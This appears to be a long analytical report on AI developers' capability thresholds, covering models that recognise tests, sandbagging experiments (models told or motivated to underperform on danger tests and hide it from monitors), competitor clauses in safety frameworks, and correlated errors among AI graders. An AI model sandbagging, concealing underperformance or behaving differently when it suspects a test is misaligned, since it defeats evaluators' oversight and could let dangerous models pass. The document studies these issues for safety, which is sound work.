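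### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters for thresholds only if the model also behaves differently in the two.

Models' ability to recognize tests is well established. In 2024, Anthropic reported that Claude 3 Opus, during a test that hid an odd sentence in a long text, had speculated that someone put the sentence there to check whether it was paying attention. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured the ability more systematically by showing 12 models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asking which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three companies' families scored highest.

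These figures probably overstate what models notice without being asked. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble a company's traffic, and the style of the model that wrote a transcript affected the answers. But models do raise the possibility of a test unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in these tests was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

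Whether awareness changes behaviour is harder to establish. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal activity that corresponds to a model's sense of being tested, and the model's behaviour on safety tests shifted. That is good evidence of a causal link in those models. OpenAI got a more reassuring result when it replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with Astra and its predecessor Sol, and found 53% fewer serious misbehaviour flags for Astra. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model had mentioned it, the reduction was 57%, so spoken suspicion does not explain the improvement, though unspoken suspicion still might. In a passage quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

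Most of this research concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. A model that detects signs of an honesty test can look good by acting honestly. In a skill test, a model normally looks good by trying hard, so detecting signs of the test would lower its score only if it also had an incentive to do badly.

### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on an evaluation, would undermine a capability threshold more directly than anything else in this section, because a dangerous model would get the same low score as a harmless one. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes a theoretical setting in which a perfectly rational agent sandbags because it has to trade performance against its own survival. Real models may not have survival as a goal, so the experiments test both whether models can sandbag and whether they do.

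They can. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to hide the underperformance, the company's monitoring mostly failed to detect it.

In *Propensities Please* (2026), Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues gave a model a motive to underperform instead of a direct order. They instructed Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it from its developers. They then gave it ordinary data-analysis questions. Some came with a note that the questions stood in for a dangerous-capability test and that the developers would treat a high score as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it.

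In about half of the cases with the note, Kimi's reasoning showed doubt that the test was really about dangerous capabilities, and it then usually answered properly. So the researchers trained it further on invented documents that described such tests as real and consequential. Its doubts almost disappeared, and it underperformed on 96% of the questions with the note, but still on none without it. For a model with this goal, the main obstacle to sandbagging was doubt about the test. Real frameworks are public and attach consequences to high scores, so a future model could learn about them without invented documents.

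But Kimi had its goal only because the researchers supplied it. They first looked for models that would hide their intentions without such instructions, and none of the 13 open-weight models they tried did so reliably. Those trials used threats such as decommissioning, not danger tests, and left out the leading closed models. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites a 2024 report by Meinke and colleagues in which models strategically underperformed without being told to. The models read in a document that if they scored high in arithmetic, their developers would train the skill away, and some then gave wrong answers. Because the document gave them a motive, the result shows that a model can act on one without instructions, but not that models sandbag in ordinary danger tests.

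An evaluator may not be able to tell from the answers alone whether a model is underperforming on purpose. Psychologists who suspect a patient of faking memory loss look for scores below chance. On questions with four options, someone who truly doesn't know the answers should get about 25% right, and someone who gets far fewer must know the right answers in order to avoid them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* found that small models told to underperform came to favour certain answer positions rather than avoid the right answers. Astra's 68.9% was far above chance and would have looked like the honest score of a somewhat weaker model. Researchers can build test cases in which they know whether a model is sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) used models that show their full ability only after a password, but an evaluator who faces a real sandbagger has no password to try.

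No developer has publicly attributed a threshold decision to evaluation awareness or sandbagging. The nearest case involves a risk estimate rather than a threshold decision. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because successful sandbagging would leave no evidence except an unremarkable score.

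### Which way the error points

In the mortgage study, people changed their behaviour. Defaults eventually exposed the error, and a statistician could fit a better model to newer data. The problem would be harder to correct if an AI model could itself recognize tests and had a reason to fail them. New questions would not help if the model recognized those too, and waiting for real-world outcomes is a poor way to learn whether a model can help build weapons. The ability to deceive may also grow along with the abilities being tested. When OpenAI told Sol and Astra to underperform on a set of software tasks, Astra did but Sol did not.

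However, ordinary training rewards success, and a model that has learned to do its best on every task will also do its best on danger tests. To sandbag, it would have to make an exception. Since a capability threshold rewards low scores and almost everything else in AI development rewards high ones, evaluators can't assume that a distorted test understates danger and have to work out the direction of the distortion for each test.

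On one of OpenAI's biology tests, safety training left it unclear whether Astra had reached the threshold. The test has 60 questions on the practical know-how behind biological weapons, and the threshold is 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. It declined to answer another 16 fully because OpenAI had trained it to be careful with such subjects. OpenAI counts those as correct, which raises the score to 90%. The first figure is almost certainly too low and the second probably too high. Astra would have reached 80% by answering 10 of the 16 correctly. The commentary *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that the few large jumps in Astra's biology scores are probably artifacts of this scoring method, and OpenAI agrees that they mostly reflect its safety training.

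The adjustment mattered little in this case, because two of OpenAI's four tests at this level were above their lines without it and the company treated Astra as High as a precaution. But the adjustment corrects only for open refusals. If a model quietly lowered its score by 16 points, as Astra did on WMDP when told to, even the generous figure of 90% would fall to 74%, below the line.

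## Do the rules loosen when competition is strongest?

A developer can correctly conclude that a model is over a threshold and still apply weaker safeguards than planned if its framework lets the safeguards depend on what competitors do. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all address competitors in their frameworks, though in different ways.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced a provision that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. The framework discusses this under the heading "Marginal risk", which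 means the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models and other available tools already create. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the new framework objected to the provision.

Google DeepMind makes a more general statement, which does not by itself permit anything. It writes that certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". In an earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called security a "collective-action problem", because one company's efforts achieve much less if the others don't do the same. For example, if thieves can easily steal one company's model, strong security around an equally capable model elsewhere does less to protect the public.

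Anthropic's clause has changed the most, as GovAI has documented. In 2023, the company said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The 2024 version applied much more widely, because Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate the danger.

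Anthropic used to promise strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them. Under its 2026 policy, it promises weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. The two rules would have similar results if developers knew exactly what their competitors were doing, but Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in. The weaker safeguards then stay in place, whereas the old rule would have kept the strong ones.

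The reversal affects only future safeguards. Anthropic has kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and promises to maintain them whatever its competitors do. It has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from those competitors have already released. If it uses marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These extra duties apply only if Anthropic determines that the industry as a whole is imposing high risk, so the company still has some incentive to conclude that the risk is low.

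### Ten small steps

Even a strict limit on marginal risk can allow total risk to grow. Suppose that developers may release a model if it adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, compared with a world that already has the last competitor's model. Ten releases follow one another, and each adds 0.1 points. Every release is well within the limit, but together they add

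10 × 0.1 = 1 percentage point

which is five times what any single release may add. Nobody has broken the rule or misreported a measurement. If the rule had compared each model with the world before the first release, the third model would have failed, because it would have brought the total to 0.3.

The capability thresholds are less exposed to this drift because developers compare a model's abilities with a fixed baseline. The drift occurs when developers decide how much protection a model over the threshold needs by comparing it with competitors' latest releases. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise "meaningfully" would prevent the drift if the company added up all the increases since a fixed date, but not if it judged each adjustment separately. The announcement does not specify which it would do.

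Each developer's marginal risk can also be zero even when their models together add risk. Suppose two developers each release a model that could help attackers build a known weapon, and attackers need only one of the models. Together, the models add one percentage point of risk, but withdrawing just one would not reduce that risk. Each developer can therefore truthfully report that its own model adds no marginal risk.

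The argument from marginal risk is much weaker for accidents than for misuse. Attackers can switch to the least protected model, so extra safeguards on the others may achieve little. But if two companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster by losing control of a model, the chance of at least one disaster is about 2%, and one company's carelessness does not reduce the other's risk. A clause that applies to all kinds of danger could therefore excuse a developer from precautions that would have worked whatever its competitors did.

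### The loose half of the cycle

Bank capital rules tighten in a bust, when they can force banks to sell assets or cut lending, and loosen in a boom, when calm markets lower measured risk and let banks take on more risk. Competitor clauses are closer to the boom case because they loosen during a race. In both cases, the rule is loosest while danger is building up. But a bank in a boom usually believes that risk is low, whereas a developer invokes a competitor clause because it thinks the world has become more dangerous.

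For AI developers, the shared signal is a competitor's release instead of a market price. Like a price, a release has two roles. It is evidence of what attackers can already get, and it helps determine how much protection other developers have to provide. But it is much less precise than a price, which everyone can see, because competitors can't easily observe each other's safeguards and know even less about models that a company uses only internally. A developer might weaken its safeguards because it wrongly believes a competitor's are weak.

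Value-at-risk (VaR) limits can amplify a crash when many funds react to the same signal, the limits leave them no alternative, and their reactions add to the danger. Competitor clauses partly meet the first condition. Every developer can see a competitor's careless release, but their frameworks provide for different responses.

The second condition does not hold. A fund that exceeds its VaR limit has to sell, but under its clause, OpenAI "may" adjust its rules and doesn't have to. The pressure to keep up with a careless competitor comes from the market and would exist without the clause. The clause only removes an obstacle to giving in to that pressure.

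The third condition could hold, and it is the most worrying. A developer that lowers its safeguards may become the competitor "without comparable safeguards" that others cite when they lower theirs. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the competitor would limit this. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempted attacks and a competitor's stop 60%. If OpenAI judged that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, it could go down to 65%. A third developer with the same clause could do the same, but both would have to stay above 60%. Safeguards would fall towards those of the least careful developer, and would fall further only if someone went lower. Even if safeguards kept stopping 65% of attacks, the remaining risk might grow as models become more capable.

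### Has anyone used these clauses?

No developer appears to have invoked such a clause. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, so its use of the clause should be easy to notice. Anthropic wrote in its July 2026 policy that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, "has not yet arisen".

OpenAI tightened its rules when it came under pressure in August 2026. After the Hugging Face breach and the preliminary findings on Astra, it made its new monitoring mandatory for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at least as capable as Sol. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and Axios reported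 that many Astra and cyber projects would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard. OpenAI later said that pausing had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

This counts against the idea that developers always loosen their rules in a race, but it is a weak test of the clause. OpenAI had just had an embarrassing breach, so caution was easier to justify within the company and carelessness would have been more damaging publicly. The clause applies only when a competitor releases a dangerous system with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI has not publicly identified such a competitor, so how it would behave in that situation is still unknown.

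The clause may also matter less than its critics think, because developers can loosen their safeguards without one. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues argue in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that OpenAI's framework does not commit it to any particular safety practice. If they are right, OpenAI is largely free to decide what protection is sufficient, even when no competitor has done anything. A developer can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic never publicly invoked its escape clause, but in February 2026 it dropped the promise that the clause limited.

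### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic defends dropping the promise by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others continued, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic says it is still free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer.

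Karnofsky doubts that competition among developers is currently a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would like all of them to slow down. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of the leaders as an opportunity. He expects a pause by Anthropic would also make it look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He thinks a pause by one company could become a good idea later, but he does not trust anyone to specify the right conditions in advance.

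An invented example shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that only the first company to build a very powerful model matters, and that a careless company's model would carry a 6% risk of catastrophe. If a careful company stays in the race, it has a 70% chance of being first, but hurrying raises its model's risk to 4%. If it pauses, its model's risk falls to 1%, but it has only a 20% chance of being first.

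stay in the race: 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 6% = 4.6%

pause: 0.2 × 1% + 0.8 × 6% = 5.0%

With these numbers, staying in the race is slightly safer, which supports Anthropic's argument. But pausing would be safer if hurrying raised the careful company's risk above about 4.6%, or if the pause led the careless company to hurry less and take more care, so that its risk fell below 5.5%. The argument therefore holds only if the careful company stays considerably more careful than its competitors even while racing them.

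Several commenters on Karnofsky's account of the rewrite questioned this. One argued that a cautious developer can no longer reasonably be called cautious if it moves as fast as it can to keep up with an incautious one. Another thought it better to have at least one company that promises to prove its models safe, because otherwise releasing models without such proof becomes standard industry practice.

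Other commenters felt misled. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that if the promise had always depended on competitors, the text should have made that clear. Karnofsky replied that his own writing had always discussed escape clauses, and METR's original proposal for such policies included one. In METR's version, though, a company that used the clause would have to tell its employees, board and the state authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. GovAI notes that Anthropic's clause was in a footnote and that the company did not correct people who thought the promise was binding.

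GovAI thinks the collective-action problem is real but sees several drawbacks in the change. A pause would have credibly signaled danger and might have led to collective action, but a report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk while justifying a release will not have the same effect. GovAI adds that if Anthropic believes only strong regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for it. Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

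Even so, GovAI prefers the rewrite to keeping the promise and later using the escape clause. The clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. GovAI also doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. If that is right, dropping the promise reduced safety less than it seemed to. But a promise that a company is unlikely to keep can still discourage it from going ahead, because everyone can see when the company breaks it.

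By Anthropic's account, the company made the change before the situation that justified it had arrived. If it had waited, it could have seen whether competitors did race ahead with weak safeguards. Karnofsky conceded that keeping the old policy until then would not obviously have been wrong, but he thought the policy was already distorting risk assessments and plans. The rewrite is therefore good evidence that expected competition can loosen a framework, but weaker evidence that competition alone did so, because Anthropic also wanted to fix a policy it thought was working badly.

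### Pressure to match the stronger safeguards

Competitors can also push one another to strengthen their safeguards, and Anthropic's 2026 policy contains three promises meant to encourage this. The first applies if Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development as needed until it can do so or loses its lead. The second applies if every competitor that has such a model, or is close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their overall level of protection, delaying development if necessary.

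Both promises require evidence about competitors that Anthropic will often lack, and neither covers the most likely case, a close race in which some developers are careful and others are not. They could still matter soon, because in November 2026 Anthropic judged that it had met the research threshold, based on models it expected to build. Whether the first promise applies may now depend mainly on how close Anthropic's competitors are.

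The third promise, "general upleveling", does not depend on a threshold. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so. This is the reverse of a clause that lets a developer weaken its safeguards because a competitor has weak ones. The cost limit makes the promise easier to keep, but it also excludes the most expensive safeguards, which competition is most likely to discourage.

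Many developers modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but evidence that they copy each other's safeguards is harder to find. Karnofsky now expects less from companies competing over the text of their policies and more from committed employees at one company doing something useful that other companies then copy. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adopting its new risk reports.

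Some developers now want to act together. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies, although Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be difficult. If all the leading developers had to meet the same minimum threshold, they would have less reason to follow a careless competitor, but they would also rely more on the same tests.

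## Do shared tests produce shared blind spots?

Suppose that five developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and that each developer's tests have a 10% chance of missing it. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five developers miss the danger is

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same test, the chance is one in ten. The expected number of misses is the same in both cases, 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, but with a shared test the misses all come at once.

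A shared test also lowers the chance that at least one developer misses the danger, from 41% with independent tests (1 − 0.9⁵) to 10%. For misuse, this may be the more important figure, because attackers need only one unprotected model. Independent tests are clearly safer if a developer that finds the danger warns the others and they act on the warning, or if five simultaneous misses do much more than five times the harm of one.

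### The regulator's dilemma

Economists have described a similar trade-off in how banks invest. Suppose two banks can buy two assets whose losses are independent. Each year, each asset has a 9% chance of losing 20% of its value and a 1% chance of losing 50%, and a bank fails if its portfolio loses 20% or more. If each bank puts all its money into a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and both fail 1% of the time. If both banks split their money equally between the assets, a 20% loss on one asset alone no longer makes them fail, and each bank's chance of failing drops to 2.8%. But the banks now hold the same portfolio and always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 2.8%.

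Wolf Wagner concluded in *Diversification at Financial Institutions and Systemic Crises* (2010) that diversification makes each bank safer but joint failures more likely. Nicholas Beale and colleagues described a similar problem in *Individual versus Systemic Risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) and suggested that regulators could encourage banks to diversify in different ways.

Both arguments assume that joint failures do disproportionate harm. In the example, separate portfolios are better only if a double failure does more than ten times as much harm as a single one. That is conceivable for banks, because when only one fails, the other can take over its customers. For AI developers, the counterpart of diversification is for everyone to adopt the best available set of tests. Each developer then misses fewer dangers, but developers are more likely to miss the same ones.

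Regulation can make firms more alike. In *The paradox of perfect supervision*, Danielsson argues that when supervisors target specific risks, banks cluster around the same models and responses, and dangerous risks emerge where supervisors are not looking. However, his essay offers no measurements, and in the Basel Committee's comparison of 32 large banks, assessments of the same borrowers differed considerably even though supervisors had approved the banks' models under common rules.

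Insurers provide a more concrete example. In a survey of firms in Bermuda, the share that used only one company's catastrophe model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, while the share that used all three main vendors fell from 21% to zero. Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer (2021), in *A simulation of the insurance industry*, blame this concentration partly on Solvency II, EU rules that require insurers to use certified risk models. In their simulation, defaults became more likely when the industry relied on few models. This supports the argument about shared errors, but the survey is weaker evidence that regulation caused the concentration. Solvency II took effect only in 2016, when just 3% of the Bermuda firms still used all three vendors, though firms may have prepared for it early.

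### What AI developers share

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with test results from the companies' system cards for new models. Most examples in the table come from this comparison.

| What developers share | Example | How they could miss the same danger |
|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | All three companies have thresholds for biology and automated AI research | Dangers outside the usual categories get less testing |
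| Public benchmarks | OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test | The questions cover laboratory know-how and say little about other steps in an attack |
| Outside evaluators | Models from both companies have attempted a simulated network attack studied by the UK's AI Security Institute | A flaw in the simulation would affect the results for both |
| Elicitation | The main results on that simulation use the same budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) | Both companies' models could do more with a larger budget |
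| AI graders | Language models often judge other models' answers | Graders from different companies could accept the same wrong answer |

The overlap is especially close in biology. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, compares the thresholds of six developers as of May 2025. All six developers ask, in some form, whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to make a biological weapon. According to the brief, they fully agree only that it is important to measure help for low-skilled attackers. Help for experts, who might create something worse, gets less attention.

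Developers' biology tests also share a gap. Anterola and colleagues find that the tests concentrate on planning and laboratory knowledge, while the later practical stages have no agreed test for AI. Thresholds are not an obvious cause, since those stages are hard to test safely with or without a threshold.

The tests overlap more across companies than the duties that follow from them. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, attempted the same 32-step simulated network attack. GPT-5.5 completed all the steps in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview did so in three of ten at first, and in six of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, although it gave its model only to selected organizations, as Epoch AI noted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). If the simulation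 had wrongly made both models look harmless, the difference between the companies' thresholds would not have helped.

### How similar are AI systems' mistakes?

No published study appears to measure how often different developers' danger tests miss the same thing. Researchers have instead measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter most where developers use AI models to grade answers, search for flaws or check other models.

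*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Some agreement above 33% is expected, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others, to people as well as models. But more accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as they improved.

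A model that grades from its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer it would have given itself, so it tends to overrate weaker models. It will also reject a correct answer outside its knowledge, so it tends to underrate stronger models, as Kim and colleagues found. The second error is the dangerous one for a capability threshold because it arises when an older model grades a newer, more capable one. A reliable answer key largely avoids the problem, but expert-level tasks often don't have one.

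Using a different company's model as the grader may not be enough to avoid shared blind spots. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. In one case, a Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

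A panel of graders helps less than its size suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which gives

effective votes = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number of effective votes above about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Still, the equivalent figure for human annotators was 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes across three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models.

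Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often all of them fail. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a statistical model built from the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on 2.3%. The result depends on only 17 problems, and a few errors in the answer key could produce much the same pattern.

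Other studies also suggest that different models make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models on 568 questions. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by twelve different models often failed the same software tests. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

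It is tempting to conclude that developers should simply mix models from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why this may achieve little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept the same false claim with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

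With both error rates at 10% and a correlation of 0.36, the probability of both errors occurring together is 4.2%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 3.3%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 2.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured these two average correlations for pairs of models within a family and pairs from different families, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. With that method, pairs from different families jointly accepted false claims only slightly less often than pairs within a family (8.9% versus 9.8%). With another method, they did so slightly more often (8.9% versus 8.4%). A more accurate checker from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from a different family.

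### Dangers outside the frameworks

Better tests do not help with a danger that nobody thinks to test for. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most developers scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. Their frameworks concentrated on fixed categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not define a process for detecting new kinds of threat.

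The study graded written commitments, so a company that searches widely for new dangers without promising to do so would score badly. The scores also depend on judgement, and several companies have since revised their frameworks. But the finding is consistent with OpenAI's framework, which sets no threshold for a danger that nobody knows how to measure, so no test result can require the company to act on that danger.

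It is less clear whether thresholds cause the neglect of other dangers. Without thresholds, developers might still study the same few dangers, because experts and governments worry about those most. Thresholds could still worsen the neglect by attaching deadlines and consequences to the listed dangers, which gives staff a reason to work on those first. Showing this would require figures on how companies divided their staff and computing power before and after they adopted frameworks, and developers do not publish them.

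The study also illustrates the regulator's dilemma, because copying the best practices would improve almost every framework but make them all more alike. The median framework scored 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54%. But it would score only 47% on risk identification, so companies that copied these practices would still have many of the same gaps.

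### The case for a common minimum

Differences between developers also cause problems. Anterola and colleagues argue that when outsiders can't compare thresholds, a company can adopt a weaker or vaguer one and still claim to be as careful as its competitors, which then feel pressure to follow. This argument relies more on incentives than on recorded cases, and no developer is known to have lowered its safeguards under a competitor clause. But the problem of comparison is real, since Anthropic and OpenAI faced similar cyber results in April 2026 under very different written commitments.

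They propose a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, though companies could still set stricter thresholds of their own. How much this would achieve depends on the danger.

For cyber operations, the proposal would trigger stronger safeguards if a model completed the whole 32-step attack even once under fixed conditions, including a budget of 100 million tokens. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered them, but no earlier model in the comparison would have. To avoid acting on a lucky result, the proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success always meets this requirement, so it gives no protection against luck. How easily a model triggers the safeguards then depends on the number of attempts, which the proposal requires evaluators to fix in advance. A model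 that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering them in ten attempts and a 79% chance in thirty.

The fixed token budget also creates a shared blind spot. Models kept improving on the simulation as their budgets grew, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed if a well-funded attacker gave it more.

For automated research, the proposed floor is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months, measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Anterola and colleagues derive it by comparing the extra progress that would trigger Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds:

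twice the trend for a year: (2 − 1) × 12 = 12 extra months of progress

five times the trend for three months: (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 extra months of progress

The totals match, but the two rules respond to different things. A company that progressed at twice the trend for five years would gain five extra years of progress without triggering the proposed floor. By the paper's calculation, Anthropic was progressing at about 2.7 times its earlier trend when it released Mythos Preview, well below the fivefold rate that would trigger the floor. Anthropic's own threshold is more sensitive, and the company announced in November that it had met that threshold. The common floor would thus mainly constrain companies with weaker thresholds or none.

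For biology, the paper finds the evidence too thin to set a floor. No existing test meets all three requirements of covering the whole process, leaving room for models to improve, and having been checked by several companies. Sophisticated biological attacks are also too rare for researchers to check their estimates against real events. The closest candidate is a series of trials at Anthropic that measure how much a model improves people's plans. Claude Opus 4 improved them 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 improved them 1.97-fold, just under the company's warning level of 2, but Opus 4.6 appeared slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and outsiders can't repeat them.

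Danielsson warns that common standards favour the risks that are easiest to define and measure, and the proposal follows that pattern. It offers usable floors for cyber operations and automated research, but only a list of missing evidence for biology. Listing the gaps is more honest than inventing a number, but if regulators adopted only the two available floors, developers might give biology less attention for reasons unrelated to its danger.

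### One minimum, several methods

A common minimum does not require everyone to rely on the same evidence. Suppose that the five developers all use a shared test that misses the danger 10% of the time, and each adds a test of its own that misses it half the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five miss the danger falls from 10% to

0.1 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.3%

So even weak additional tests can make a large difference. But the chance that at least one developer misses the danger falls only from 10% to 9.7%, because when the shared test fails, at least one of the five extra tests will almost certainly fail too. If attackers need only one unprotected model, using varied methods barely reduces the risk unless developers also share what they find.

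Sharing also has drawbacks. If each of the five extra tests wrongly flags a harmless ability 5% of the time, at least one will raise a false alarm in 23% of harmless cases. Developers would therefore need to check one another's warnings before restricting their models. They would also have to reveal information they may prefer to keep from competitors. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of METR's evidence on automated research.

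The methods must also fail for different reasons. Five AI graders from five companies may still accept the same wrong answer, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers or model families can overstate how diverse a group of models is. Laboratory trials, human experts and reports of real incidents are more promising additions to a benchmark because they rely on different kinds of evidence. They are also slower and more expensive, which is a reason to require them only for models that the shared test leaves in doubt. But a model that the shared test wrongly clears would then never get these extra checks. Checking some low-scoring models at random would reduce that problem.

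A minimum standard could also require each developer to spend a set amount of effort looking for dangers outside the usual categories, without prescribing where to look. Regulators could compare the effort across companies even though the searches differed. They would find it much harder to judge how good the searches were, since a company that finds nothing may have searched poorly or had nothing to find.

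## Does staying below a threshold give false assurance?

A developer's report that a model has not crossed a threshold can give false assurance in two ways. First, people may take it to mean that the model has been shown to lack the ability. The developer may have good evidence of this, such as repeated failures at a task that requires the ability, but it may only have found no convincing evidence that the model has the ability, which is also true of a model that nobody has tested. Second, people may assume that the model is safe, when a model below the threshold can still give attackers substantial help or be dangerous in a way that the threshold does not cover.

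### How much a pass is worth

Suppose that a new model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous ability. A test detects the ability in 70% of the models that have it and clears 90% of the models that don't. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability, and the test misses 60 of them. It also clears 720 of the 800 harmless ones. The chance that a model has the ability after passing is therefore

60 ÷ (60 + 720) = 7.7%

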